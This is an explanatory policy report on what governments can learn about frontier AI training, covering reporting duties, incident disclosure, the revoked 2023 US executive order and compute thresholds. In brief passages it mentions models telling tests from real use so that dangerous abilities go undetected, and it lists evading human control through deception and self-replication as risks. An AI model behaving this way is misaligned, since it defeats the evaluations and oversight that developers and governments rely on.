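# What governments can know about frontier AI training: reporting requirements and incident disclosure

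## What does it mean for a government to see frontier AI training?

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day. They answer questions, write software and increasingly work as agents, carrying out long computer tasks with little supervision. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and a few other companies, known as frontier developers, train these models. Governments want to know what these companies are building because the same models can help people attack computer networks or make weapons, and because dangerous capabilities can arise unpredictably and go undetected, as Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues argued in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023).

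A government's *visibility* is what it knows, or can find out in time to act, about the training, behaviour and failures of frontier models. Most of this information starts out inside a company, and how much of it others learn depends on the stage the model has reached.

### How developers make a frontier model, and what outsiders see

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 independent experts, divides AI development into stages that overlap in practice. Developers first gather and clean a very large amount of text, images and other data, much of it from the internet. In *pre-training*, the model processes billions or trillions of these examples while an algorithm adjusts its *weights*, the numbers that set the strength of each connection in its network, to reduce its mistakes. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and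 produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but is not yet ready for use.

An outsider may notice a data centre but cannot tell what its chips are computing, and developers seldom say. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) rated the openness of 13 companies on a 100-point scale. Training data and training compute (the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model) were among the subjects on which companies disclosed least. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. New scoring criteria and newly included companies may explain some of the drop, but some companies also became less open. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute in 2024 but withheld it in 2025.

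*Post-training* then shapes the base model for use. Developers train it further on selected examples and apply *reinforcement learning*, which rewards the outputs they want and penalises the ones they don't. The reward may reflect human preferences or, in mathematics and coding, whether the answer is correct. Outsiders see none of this process, and although they can question the finished model, its answers are a poor guide to what the developer rewarded. This lack of visibility matters more than it used to because recent gains in capability have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation when the model is used.

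Between rounds of post-training, developers run *evaluations*, tests of what the model can do and how it behaves. Companies tend to publish results for their main models, but Wan and colleagues found those results hard to use. Companies often give too little detail for outsiders to repeat the tests, and none adequately discloses how far its training data overlap with the test questions. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, it has also become more common for models to distinguish a test from real use, so everyone, including the developer, could miss a dangerous ability until after release.

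Companies often put a model to *internal use* before releasing it, and sometimes instead of releasing it. Their own staff work with the model, often to build its successor. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that a model used only by employees leaves none of the user reports, press coverage or researchers' tests that follow a public release. It may also run with fewer safeguards, since companies often keep "helpful-only" versions that comply with any request, and it may have permission to edit the company's code or start training runs. This stage can last months. OpenAI reported spending six months on safety research and testing before it released GPT-4. In the interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half of the 20 researchers who gave a clear answer expected companies to keep models capable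 of AI research internal, and a fifth expected public release. These are guesses from a small sample, but they come from people close to the work.

*Release* opens the model to customers through an app or a programming interface, or to everyone if the developer lets people download the weights. Anyone can then test it, but the records of how it was trained and how customers use it mostly stay with the company. A government that starts looking at this point is too late if it was worried about theft of the weights or something the model did inside the company.

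### Knowing and commanding

A government's ability to see frontier AI training is separate from its power to compel, fine or forbid. Political scientists make a similar distinction when they study states in general. *The Lay of the Land*, by Brambor, Goenaga and colleagues, measures the "information capacity" of states by whether they have a reliable census, a permanent statistical agency and regular statistical yearbooks. *No taxation without informational foundation*, which combines cross-national statistics with the histories of Argentina and Chile, presents evidence that this capacity helps states build their ability to tax.

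Britain sees frontier AI models through its AI Security Institute, which was founded in 2023, tests models before release and has identified dozens of vulnerabilities. But the institute has no legal power to make a company hand over a model, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri noted in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026). In September 2026, Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute* (2026) relayed reports that the institute would not get to test new models from OpenAI and Anthropic. By 11 October, the Trump administration had dropped its request that American developers not share models with the institute before release, according to a Telegraph story summarised in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Britain's access had depended on what another government wanted. *Guardrails for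 growth* (2026), by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists the lack of statutory access to models and the lack of a power to stop them as two separate gaps.

Conversely, a government can have the power to demand information without knowing whom to ask. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in September 2025, would let regulators request a company's code, data and model weights. But as Kwon and Casper observe, regulators would already have to know which companies to investigate, and they would have no reason to ask about a model used only inside a company.

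Lacking information is worse for a government than lacking authority. Anderljung and colleagues hold that all administrative enforcement depends on adequate information, so a government without it can make little use of a power to punish. A government that has information but cannot give orders can still warn, persuade, prepare its own defences or ask the legislature for new powers.

### From reading the public record to asking the companies

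In an early case for government monitoring, *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, Whittlestone and Clark (2021) proposed that governments measure AI systems and then monitor them. By measurement, they mean gathering information that reduces uncertainty about something, such as how well a system does a task. Monitoring means repeating the measurement over time to detect changes. Their proposal relied mostly on public information: research papers, scores on standard tests, and products on the market. In a footnote, they ruled out privileged access to companies' internal information. They based the proposal partly on a 2019 exercise in which the US standards agency NIST tested more than a hundred facial recognition systems and found significant differences in performance between demographic groups.

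They wanted governments to do the core of this work with their own staff. Otherwise, they predicted, the information gap between state and industry would widen, and policymakers would be caught by surprise and write hurried, uninformed laws. But their plan relied on companies continuing to publish. They suggested using published papers to estimate how much computation a new capability required, which is much harder when developers leave that figure out.

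In 2023, Anderljung and 23 colleagues, including Whittlestone and staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, went further and made visibility one of three building blocks of frontier regulation, alongside safety standards and mechanisms to ensure compliance. They said governments could gain visibility through voluntary disclosure, mandatory disclosure, audits, and legal protection for whistleblowers. They thought governments could start by increasing visibility immediately, but that licences to develop or deploy a model would be justified only for the highest-risk activities. They also warned that rules made too early might rest on a poor understanding of the technology and be hard to change.

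*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) then set out what developers could report and to whom. Government would receive the most, including the architecture, computing resources, data and training objectives of current and upcoming training runs. Rival developers and independent experts would receive only information about risks, harms and safeguards, and a developer would have to contribute reports to receive this information.

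Kolt and colleagues also note that companies might hold back to protect trade secrets and reputation, to avoid legal liability, or because they doubt that competitors would take part. They raise one objection to mandatory reporting in particular, which is that some companies may test less rigorously if the law obliges them to hand over the results. Their remedies include safe harbours, which would shield a company from liability arising from its reports, and sanctions for negligent or deliberate misreporting. Those sanctions would not apply to a company that never ran the test, because it would have nothing to misreport. Addressing that would require a rule about testing, which is a safety standard and goes beyond visibility.

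### Five components of visibility

A government's visibility has five components, and a serious weakness in one can cancel strength in the others.

*Coverage* means which developers and stages of development the government can see. Product law usually imposes duties when a product reaches the market, so a duty based on it may miss a model that never leaves the company.

*Timeliness* means that the facts arrive while officials can still act on them. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose their ability to restrain advanced AI, argues that officials should know restraint is needed before anyone builds systems that can automate AI research. Internal models make this hard because a company can keep retraining and reconnecting them with no release date to mark the change, so an accurate report may soon be out of date.

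A report needs detail to be useful. An official learns very little from being told that a company uses its model "for research". In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) propose more revealing questions, such as whether the models generally run without human steering for seconds, minutes, hours or days, and what proportion of changes to the training pipeline a human expert reviews. They propose that developers give the public high-level summaries and send the sensitive details to regulators and trusted third parties.

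*Verifiability* means that someone other than the company can check its claims. Kwon and Casper compare AI with nuclear power, where US inspectors work on site with real-time monitoring data, and with medicines, where companies must submit trial protocols and results before and during testing. Much of what governments know about frontier models comes only from the developers, who chose or were obliged to provide it, and this limits how far governments can rely on it.

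The fifth component is the ability to understand the information received, which takes staff, secure systems and analysis. Kolt and colleagues look for four traits in a government recipient: information security, technical competence, governance capacity and independence. Their definition of governance capacity includes the legal authority to respond, so part of it concerns power rather than understanding. Only a state can do some of this work. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* makes this point about national security tests, which require access to very sensitive knowledge.

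### Three kinds of reporting duty

Laws that oblige developers to report fall into three kinds, and each answers a different question.

A government that receives advance notice of training learns what a company is training or about to train. The 2023 US executive order, which President Trump revoked in 2025, called for this kind of information about models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A notice gives officials a name, a scale and a date, but it cannot include much about the finished model's abilities because the developer does not know them yet.

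A government can learn from periodic reports what a company's models are doing and how the company judges the risks. California's SB 53, for example, requires developers to provide quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. Such reports cover the long period when outsiders would otherwise see nothing of a model, but the company writes the summaries, and much can change between reports.

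Incident reports describe what has gone wrong. They can reveal a danger that nobody thought to ask about, provided that someone notices the event and recognises it as reportable. Incident reporting is also the least developed part of government oversight in many places. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), which assesses governance readiness along six dimensions, finds that countries have made the most progress in setting up institutions, while incident reporting and sharing lag behind.

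No single reporting duty is enough. A government that received only advance notices would know which training runs were planned but not how they turned out, and one that received only incident reports might not learn of a dangerous model until it did damage.

### Choices in designing incident reports

Other industries have long used incident reporting. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) examines nine such industries in the United States, from nuclear power to pesticides, and identifies seven choices that a system's designer has to make.

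| Choice | Main options |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Learning from failures, or holding someone accountable for harm |
| Who reports, and to whom | Users, victims, employees, companies, third parties, governments |
| Type of incident | Safety, rights, security |
| How far the danger had gone | A flaw, a flaw exposed to the outside world, a near miss, actual harm |
| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory |
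| Identity of the reporter | Open, confidential, anonymous |
| What follows a report | Sharing information, public disclosure, audit, regulatory action |

The purpose of an incident reporting system constrains most of its other design choices. Wei and Heim find that systems rarely achieve both learning and accountability, since people who expect a fine do not volunteer their mistakes. They suggest that a government wanting both may need two systems. The usual model for learning is the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which the US aviation regulator handed to NASA, an agency that does not regulate airlines. NASA removes identifying details, and the regulator, with some exceptions, cannot use the reports for enforcement. The system has collected more than two million reports since 1975. A close copy for the railways attracted only 23 of some 800 companies. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers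 would behave like airlines, because the developers compete hard and have been reluctant to share technical data.

The case for including near misses, events that caused no harm but could easily have done so, is that most incidents may be harmless. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents harmed nobody and fewer than 1% caused major harm. Nobody knows whether AI failures follow the same proportions, but if they are close, a duty to report only serious harm would miss most of the evidence. If the threshold is too low, however, the recipient will get too many reports of little use.

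Loose wording lets companies avoid reporting. When the US road safety agency was unclear about which defect documents it wanted, carmakers denied that defects existed or were related to safety. Some state data breach laws exempted encrypted data, so companies did not report breaches even when thieves had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed this loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%.

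Wei and Heim also recommend gathering reports from many kinds of people, because no single party sees every failure. The aviation regulator runs at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of workers, including pilots, flight attendants and technicians. Once an AI model is released, customers and firms that build products on it may notice harms that the developer misses. During internal use, the company and its employees are the only likely sources of reports. For severe incidents, Wei and Heim suggest that the company send a first notice soon after discovery, so that officials can decide whether to respond, and a fuller account after investigating.

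## What did the 2023 US order make developers report, and what ended with it?

On 30 October 2023 President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on AI, which covered hiring, housing, health care and privacy as well as safety. The reporting duties are in section 4.2 of the order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). An executive order instructs federal agencies and binds private companies only where a statute gives the president power over them. Section 4.2 therefore gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from developers, using a power that Congress had granted in 1950.

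### What companies had to report

The reporting duty applied to any company that was developing, or showed an intent to develop, a potential "dual-use foundation model". The term meant a model trained on broad data, with at least tens of billions of parameters (roughly, weights) and uses in many contexts, that was very good at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order's examples of such tasks were helping non-experts to make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically across many targets, and evading human control through deception. A model also qualified if someone could easily modify it to be very good at such tasks. It qualified even if it had safeguards, such as training to refuse questions about pathogens.

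These companies had to tell the government about any training under way or planned, including their physical and digital protections against interference by sophisticated attackers. They had to state who owned and held each model's weights and how they protected those weights. They also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers act as adversaries to find a system's flaws, and describe what they had done to make the model safer.

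The order gave NIST 270 days to write guidance on red-teaming. Until then, companies had to report the results of any red-team tests they had run on four subjects: help with biological weapons, the discovery and exploitation of software vulnerabilities, the use of software or tools to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication. Section 4.2 did not oblige them to run these tests.

Section 4.2 also did not create a system of incident reporting. A company whose weights had been stolen might have had to mention the theft when it next reported who possessed them, but the order set no deadline for reporting a breach or an accident and did not require companies to report near misses. The order's strength was that it covered even models a company meant to keep for internal use, because the duty to report began when the company intended to train a model, not when it launched a product.

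The order separately required any individual or organisation that acquired, built or held a large computing cluster to report the cluster's existence, location and total computing power, whether or not they trained models themselves. A cluster is a group of linked machines that can work together on one training run. These reports also gave officials a rough cross-check, since a very large cluster with no matching report of training would be a reason to ask questions.

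Because a model's abilities are unknown before training, the order needed a trigger that someone could calculate in advance. It told the Commerce Secretary to set technical conditions, after consulting the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence, and to update them regularly. Interim thresholds applied in the meantime:

- A model counted if its training used more than 10^26 operations.
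- A model trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, counted above 10^23 operations, a figure a thousand times lower.
- A cluster counted if its machines stood in one data centre, exchanged data at more than 100 gigabits per second and had a theoretical peak of 10^20 operations per second.

A cluster that just met the reporting threshold, running at its theoretical peak, would reach the general model threshold of 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days. Real training runs fall well short of the peak, so a month is more realistic. The order thus required reports on the location of every cluster that could train a reportable model within weeks.

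The biological threshold is harder to reconcile with the rest. The same cluster would pass 10^23 operations in about 17 minutes, so a reportable biological model could be trained on much smaller machines that nobody had to declare. And a model trained only on DNA might not have met the definition of a dual-use foundation model, which required tens of billions of parameters and uses in many contexts.

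### A 1950 law as the legal basis

The power to require reports came from the Defense Production Act of 1950. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes the act's best-known powers, under which the president can make companies put government contracts first and can lend to or buy from producers of critical goods. The AI order relied instead on a clause that lets the president require reports, inspect records and premises, and take sworn testimony where necessary or appropriate to administer the act. The clause expressly covers studies of whether American industry can support the national defence.

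Presidents have delegated this power. Executive Order 13603 of 2012 gave it to the Commerce Department, which passed it to its Bureau of Industry and Security, the agency that also runs export controls. The bureau regularly surveys industries that matter to the armed forces about topics such as employment, supply chains, finances and production.

The bureau explained why AI belonged on that list when it proposed a permanent reporting rule (Federal Register, 2024). It said that makers of aircraft, tanks, signals-intelligence equipment and cybersecurity software already build AI into their products, and that dual-use foundation models could make those products much better. Foreign governments were adopting such models too, so American suppliers would need them to stay competitive. The bureau argued that the government therefore had to know how many companies were developing these models, in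 case it had to stimulate production. The government also had to know whether the models were reliable enough for uses in which an accident could kill someone, and secure enough that an enemy could not disable or manipulate them. Hostile states or groups might also use the models to develop weapons, so the government needed the companies' red-team results to decide whether to invest in countermeasures.

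The last point is the least like what an ordinary industrial survey covers. A finding that a model helps people make pathogens concerns a threat to the country and is only indirectly relevant to what the country's factories can supply. The bureau could answer that the act's definition of "national defense" includes homeland security.

Critics thought the administration had used the act beyond its purpose. At a budget hearing in June 2024, Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from California, told Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo that Congress had meant it for wartime procurement. According to the Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Rep. Obernolte Questions Secretary Raimondo on Abuse of the DPA* (2024), Raimondo replied by citing other uses of the act, such as for semiconductors, and did not defend the legal point. The foundation opposed this use of the act, so its summary of her reply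 may be ungenerous.

The wartime objection is weak on its own, because recent administrations have used the act outside wartime. According to the Congressional Research Service, the first Trump administration and the Biden administration both invoked it against COVID-19, Biden also used it for clean energy, and the second Trump administration has used it to raise mineral and energy production. But all of those uses aimed to increase production. A better objection is that a permanent duty to disclose safety tests amounts to regulating AI, which Congress had not voted to do.

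The Bureau of Industry and Security gave this objection some support in its press release *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), which called the information vital for ensuring that AI met "stringent standards for safety and reliability". But the rule contained no such standards. It only required companies to inform the government, so a company could have reported an alarming test result and gone on training. That makes the bureau's reading of the act easier to defend, though no court appears to have ruled on it before President Trump revoked the order.

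### What the government received

On 26 January 2024, 88 days after Biden signed the order and before there was a permanent rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security issued a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop potential dual-use foundation models. Akin's *White House Announces New Rules Requiring Tech Companies to Inform Government* (2024), a law firm's note from the same day, summarises remarks in which Raimondo said the administration was preparing to use the Defense Production Act in this way and that companies would have to share information about their safety testing. The bureau later called the exercise a "pilot survey".

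By the order's first anniversary, developers had notified the Department of Commerce of their red-team results, their plans to train powerful models and the large clusters they possessed, according to the department's *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI*. The department did not name the companies, say how many there were or describe what they had found. This is partly because the act forbids officials to publish what they collect in these surveys unless the president decides that keeping it secret would harm the national defence. The rule protects trade secrets, but it also prevents anyone outside the government from judging how complete the answers were or whether officials did anything with them.

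Probably few of these reports concerned a model above the threshold. In September 2024 the bureau wrote in the Federal Register that 10^26 operations exceeded "all or virtually all models in use", citing a survey of large models from that April. It estimated that between zero and 15 companies met the thresholds for models or clusters. The lower bound of zero is odd, because the bureau had been collecting answers for months. It may have wanted to avoid revealing what companies had told it in confidence.

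If hardly any model had passed the 10^26-operation threshold, the red-team results Commerce received must have come from other models. Companies may have tested models still in training or reported on smaller models they had already released. Either is possible, because the survey went to companies planning large models as well as to those that had them. The government probably learned something about what developers intended to build and how they tested it, but neither Commerce nor the bureau identified any model that had used more than 10^26 operations.

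Some of the department's knowledge came from its AI Safety Institute, which had begun testing new models before release under agreements with two leading developers rather than under section 4.2.

### The rule proposed in September 2024

A single survey soon goes out of date because the industry changes within months. On 11 September 2024 the bureau therefore proposed a rule that would have required regular reporting, and it gave the public until 11 October to comment.

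The reporting requirement covered "U.S. persons", which meant citizens and permanent residents, anyone located in the United States, and organisations formed under American law, including their foreign branches. Universities and research centres counted as companies. The requirement did not cover a foreign developer training a model abroad, although the 2023 order separately tried to make cloud providers identify some foreign customers of American data centres.

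Each of these persons would have had to notify the bureau, by email, of any training run above 10^26 operations and any cluster above the size limit. Notices would have been due on 15 January, 15 April, 15 July and 15 October, and would have had to include plans for the following six months.

After receiving the notice, the bureau would send detailed questions, which the company had to answer within 30 days. If an answer was incomplete, the company had 14 days to correct it. If officials wanted something clarified, it had seven days to respond, though it could ask for an extension. A company with nothing new to report still had to confirm this every quarter until it had done so seven times in a row.

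The questions had to cover the order's three subjects, which were training, weights and red-team results. The bureau added a fourth, any other information about a model's safety and reliability or about risks to national security. Officials could then have asked about accidents, or about how a company used a model internally, without writing another rule, but only if they thought to ask.

Companies usually plan very large training runs well in advance, so most would have been disclosed early in the six-month forecast, but a hurried one could have been missed. A company that decided on 16 April to start a run in May would not have had to report it until 15 July, and its detailed answers might have arrived in mid-August or later, when pre-training could have been over.

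The bureau also clarified some points that the order had left vague. Most of a neural network's computation consists of multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a third, which the rule counted as two operations. Without this convention, two companies could report figures for identical runs that differed by a factor of two. The rule also defined training to include pre-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. But it gave no explicit instruction for adding these stages together, so a developer that spread its computation over several of them might have argued that no single run exceeded the threshold.

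The bureau changed the definition of a cluster and set biological models aside for a separate survey:

| | Order of October 2023 | Rule proposed in September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| General models | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations |
| Models trained mainly on biological sequences | More than 10^23 operations | Left to a separate survey |
| Cluster's theoretical peak | 10^20 operations per second | More than 10^20 operations per second, without sparsity |
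| Cluster's network speed | More than 100 gigabits per second | More than 300 gigabits per second |
| Cluster's location | One data centre | No condition |

Some of these changes narrowed the duty. A cluster needed a faster network to qualify, and the phrase "without sparsity" excluded the higher speeds that chipmakers advertise for calculations in which the chip can skip zeros. Dropping the location condition widened the duty. Under the order, an owner could have argued that machines in two neighbouring data centres were separate clusters, even if they were used for the same model. The proposed rule's test was only whether the machines were connected.

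Reporting would have taken companies little time. The bureau estimated that all new respondents together would spend 5,000 hours a year on it. Divided among 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or roughly two months of one employee's time. The bureau said the companies likely to qualify were all well-resourced technology companies.

The bureau asked in particular for comments on how often companies should report, where the thresholds should be, and how it should collect and store information it called "extremely sensitive". The last question is surprising, because the bureau had sent out the first survey eight months earlier. A file describing how every leading developer protects its weights would be very useful to a thief, so a government that gathers such information has to guard it at least as well as the companies do.

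Verification was the weakest part of the proposal. The Defense Production Act allows the government to inspect premises and records and to question people under oath, but the proposed rule provided only for written questions and answers. Officials could have sent back an incomplete answer, but they would have needed another source of information or the act's stronger powers to discover a false one.

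The government had not finalized the proposal when the administration changed, 101 days after the comment period closed. No company had yet been required to send the government a quarterly notice.

### The revocation

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, the first day of his new term, through Executive Order 14148, which cancelled dozens of Biden's orders and memoranda. The stated justification was a general objection to the previous administration's policies, with no reason specific to AI.

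Executive Order 14179 gave the reasons three days later. It described some existing AI policies as barriers to American innovation, made it national policy to sustain American dominance in AI, and called for systems free from ideological bias. It also told senior officials to review everything agencies had done under the revoked order and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy. Press accounts often conflate the two orders. Government Technology's *Govt., Industry Respond to Federal Info Request on AI Plan*, for instance, attributes the revocation to Trump's order on AI. Neither order discussed the reports developers had already sent, or whether officials had found them useful.

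When the order ended, the Commerce Secretary no longer had to require developers to report their training plans, their protection of weights or their red-team results, or require the owners of large clusters to declare them. The thresholds of 10^26 and 10^23 operations lost their legal effect, as did the instruction to keep them up to date. The proposed rule was meant to carry out the order and had cited it as one of its legal authorities, so it lost that authority.

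Trump had withdrawn the instruction to question developers, but the government still had the power to do so under the Defense Production Act, which did not change. The bureau could also keep the answers it already had, but they described training plans from 2024 and would soon have been of little use. The government lost the chance to compare each quarter's answers with the last, which could have shown that a company was expanding its plans or testing less thoroughly.

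### Orders, rules and statutes

An executive order has advantages for a government that wants to act quickly. Biden's order produced a compulsory survey in less than three months, and it let the Commerce Department adjust the thresholds without going back to Congress. Anderljung and colleagues' worry that early rules would be hard to change therefore did not apply to section 4.2.

But the flexibility also covered whether the government would collect the information at all. A statute could require developers to report and let an agency set the thresholds, so that officials could correct a bad threshold but a new president could not abolish the duty alone. A final rule would have been harder to repeal than an order but easier than a statute. To repeal a rule, an agency must normally publish a proposal, take comments and give reasons that a court can review, which takes months and leaves a record.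 Even then, an administration that did not want the information could have sent companies perfunctory questions and ignored the answers.

The Defense Production Act also shows that a statute can be an unreliable basis for reporting requirements if it has an expiry date. Most of the act's powers, including the one to demand information, expire unless Congress keeps extending them. Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, counts at least 53 reauthorisations since 1950 and at least two lapses in the last 40 years, the more recent from October to November 2025. In December 2025 Congress moved the expiry date from 30 January to 30 September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). A stopgap spending act then moved it to 11 December 2026. That act became law in early September, four weeks before the previous deadline, according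 to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*.

So in early December 2026 the power is still available, but it expires within days. The delegation of that power also remains intact. The White House's *Adjusting Certain Delegations Under the Defense Production Act* (2026), a September order, amends the 2012 order on which the bureau relied but leaves it in force. The bureau also continues to survey industry. In November it and the Department of War announced a survey of about 500 manufacturers on obstacles to 3D printing, which Newsroom America lists under the Defense Production Act. A president who wanted to know what frontier developers were training could order a similar survey without new legislation, on the same legal theory that Obernolte disputed in 2024.

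The House Committee on Financial Services voted 41–0 in April 2026 for a bill that would extend the act until 30 September 2031. By mid-August, according to the Congressional Research Service, nobody had introduced a companion bill in the Senate. If Congress passes neither that bill nor another short extension by 11 December, the legal basis for the 2023 reporting duty will lapse too.

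## Is training compute still a good trigger for reporting?

A reporting duty needs a test for which companies it covers. The 2023 order used training compute, with a general threshold of 10^26 operations. The EU's AI Act uses 10^25, and California's SB 53 uses 10^26. New York and South Korea have also passed laws with compute triggers, and an early draft of a Chinese AI law listed training compute among its criteria. The idea gained support when developers improved their models mainly by enlarging pre-training, which is now only one of their methods.

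### Why lawmakers chose compute

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) makes a detailed case for using training compute as a trigger. It starts from scaling laws, the finding that a model's prediction errors fall predictably as developers use more compute to train it. Models with fewer errors tend to be better at practical tasks, and more capable models can do more harm if people misuse them or rely on them when they fail. Each of these relationships is loose, and Heim and Koessler call compute "a very crude proxy for risk".

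The practical advantages are easier to defend. Companies plan large training runs carefully because of the expense, so they know roughly how much compute a model will need before they start. Heim and Koessler estimated that 10^25 operations cost about $7 million and 10^26 about $70 million at 2024 rental prices, not counting staff or earlier experiments. A threshold at that level spares universities and most small companies. It is also hard to evade. A developer could make a model fail a test on purpose, but if it cuts training compute without better methods, it gets a worse model. A cloud company can also confirm how much compute a customer used without seeing the model or its data.

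### How to calculate it

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give two methods. For many large language models, a simple approximation is enough:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

In the formula C ≈ 6PD, C is the training compute, P is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) processed in training. The 6 is the approximate number of arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. Predicting the next token takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more.

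A model with 10^12 parameters and 2 × 10^13 training tokens therefore needs 6 × 10^12 × 2 × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^26 operations. That is 20% above California's threshold and 12 times the EU's. This calculation counts every parameter, but many models use only some of their parameters for each token. For those models, P should include only the active parameters. If this model used a tenth of its parameters for each token, it would need 1.2 × 10^25 operations, just above the EU threshold and far below California's.

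The other method starts from the hardware. A developer multiplies the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved, known as utilisation. A cluster with a peak of 10^20 operations per second, the size that the 2023 order made reportable, would contain about 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, assuming the per-chip speed the Commission uses in its examples. At 40% utilisation, it performs 4 × 10^19 operations per second, so it reaches 10^25 operations in less than three days and 10^26 in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

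Officials would therefore get little warning if a law required notice only after the running total crossed the threshold. The AI Act requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. A provider that waited until it had crossed 10^25 operations, then used the full two weeks, would have performed 5.8 × 10^25 operations on this cluster by the time it gave notice. So the Commission expects providers to estimate the total before the large pre-training run begins and to notify it within two weeks of that estimate. If a 29-day run began the day after the estimate, the notice could still arrive when training was almost half over.

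Estimates can also be wrong. The Commission accepts a margin of 30%, so a provider that honestly expected to use 8 × 10^24 operations might use 1.04 × 10^25, which is above the threshold. The Commission asks providers below the threshold to keep monitoring their compute and to notify it if they reach the threshold.

### What the EU and California include

The EU AI Act and California's SB 53 can give different compute totals for the same model. The AI Act refers to *cumulative* compute, which the European Commission interprets as all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, with some exceptions. The Commission's guidelines do not bind companies, but it will base its enforcement of the act on them. SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other material modifications"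 by the developer.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | More than 10^25 operations | More than 10^26 operations |
| Effect of passing it | The law presumes systemic risk, which the provider can contest | The model is a "frontier model" |
| Pre-training | Included | Included |
| Developer's later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Included | Included |
| Generating private synthetic training data | Included, even for discarded samples | Not mentioned |
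| Training a larger model for the new one to imitate | Excluded | Not mentioned |
| Evaluations and failed experiments | Excluded | Not mentioned |
| Running the finished model for users | Excluded | Excluded |

A model's training compute count could vary greatly depending on how the rules treat synthetic data, meaning training examples generated by a model. If a developer generates 100 solutions to a problem and trains on the best ten, the Commission wants it to include the compute for all 100. A Californian developer could argue that generating examples is not training.

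Both laws place fewer demands on companies that adapt another developer's model. Under the European Commission's *General FAQ*, such a company takes on a provider's duties only if the adaptation uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. SB 53 applies to a person who has used, or intends to use, more compute than the threshold, so a start-up that lightly fine-tunes a very large open model would probably not be covered.

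The Commission can change the EU threshold itself, through secondary legislation. California's Department of Technology must review the state's definitions by 1 January 2027 and annually after that, but can only make recommendations to the legislature. According to AGORA's text of the law, the department must consider whether developers can tell early on that they are covered, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. A compute threshold does well on all three criteria, which may make the department reluctant to replace it.

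### How many models exceed the thresholds

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, estimates that 33 publicly disclosed models were trained using at least 10^25 operations. The newest entries on its list date from about mid-2025, so the list is mainly useful for showing how much an outsider can work out. Epoch AI labels nine of the estimates high-precision, 14 low-precision and ten speculative. It thinks another 22 models fall below the threshold but could not rule out that they reach it.

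Only two models on the list have an estimate above 10^26. One is xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, an estimate Epoch AI rates as high-precision. The other is Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at 1.5 × 10^26, but this estimate is speculative, with a plausible range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26. Several others, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, have no estimate, only a judgement that they probably exceed 10^25.

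When a developer publishes too little for a direct calculation, Epoch AI infers compute from the model's scores on standard tests. It checked this method on models whose compute is known, and the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B, for example, used 7.9 × 10^24 operations, but the method gave 1.5 × 10^25, which would have wrongly put the model above the EU threshold. Epoch AI does not use the method for reasoning models such as o1, which work through a problem at length before answering, because their scores may relate differently to training compute. Most leading models are now reasoning models, so the method has become less useful for them.

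Forecasts are rougher still. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 (10 in its conservative scenario and 80 in its aggressive one) and more than 200 by the start of 2030. These figures cover only publicly known notable models and count a base model and its later versions as one. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that developers increasingly withhold the number of parameters and the size of the training data, the two numbers in the 6 × P × D formula. Without them, nobody outside the companies can check the projection properly.

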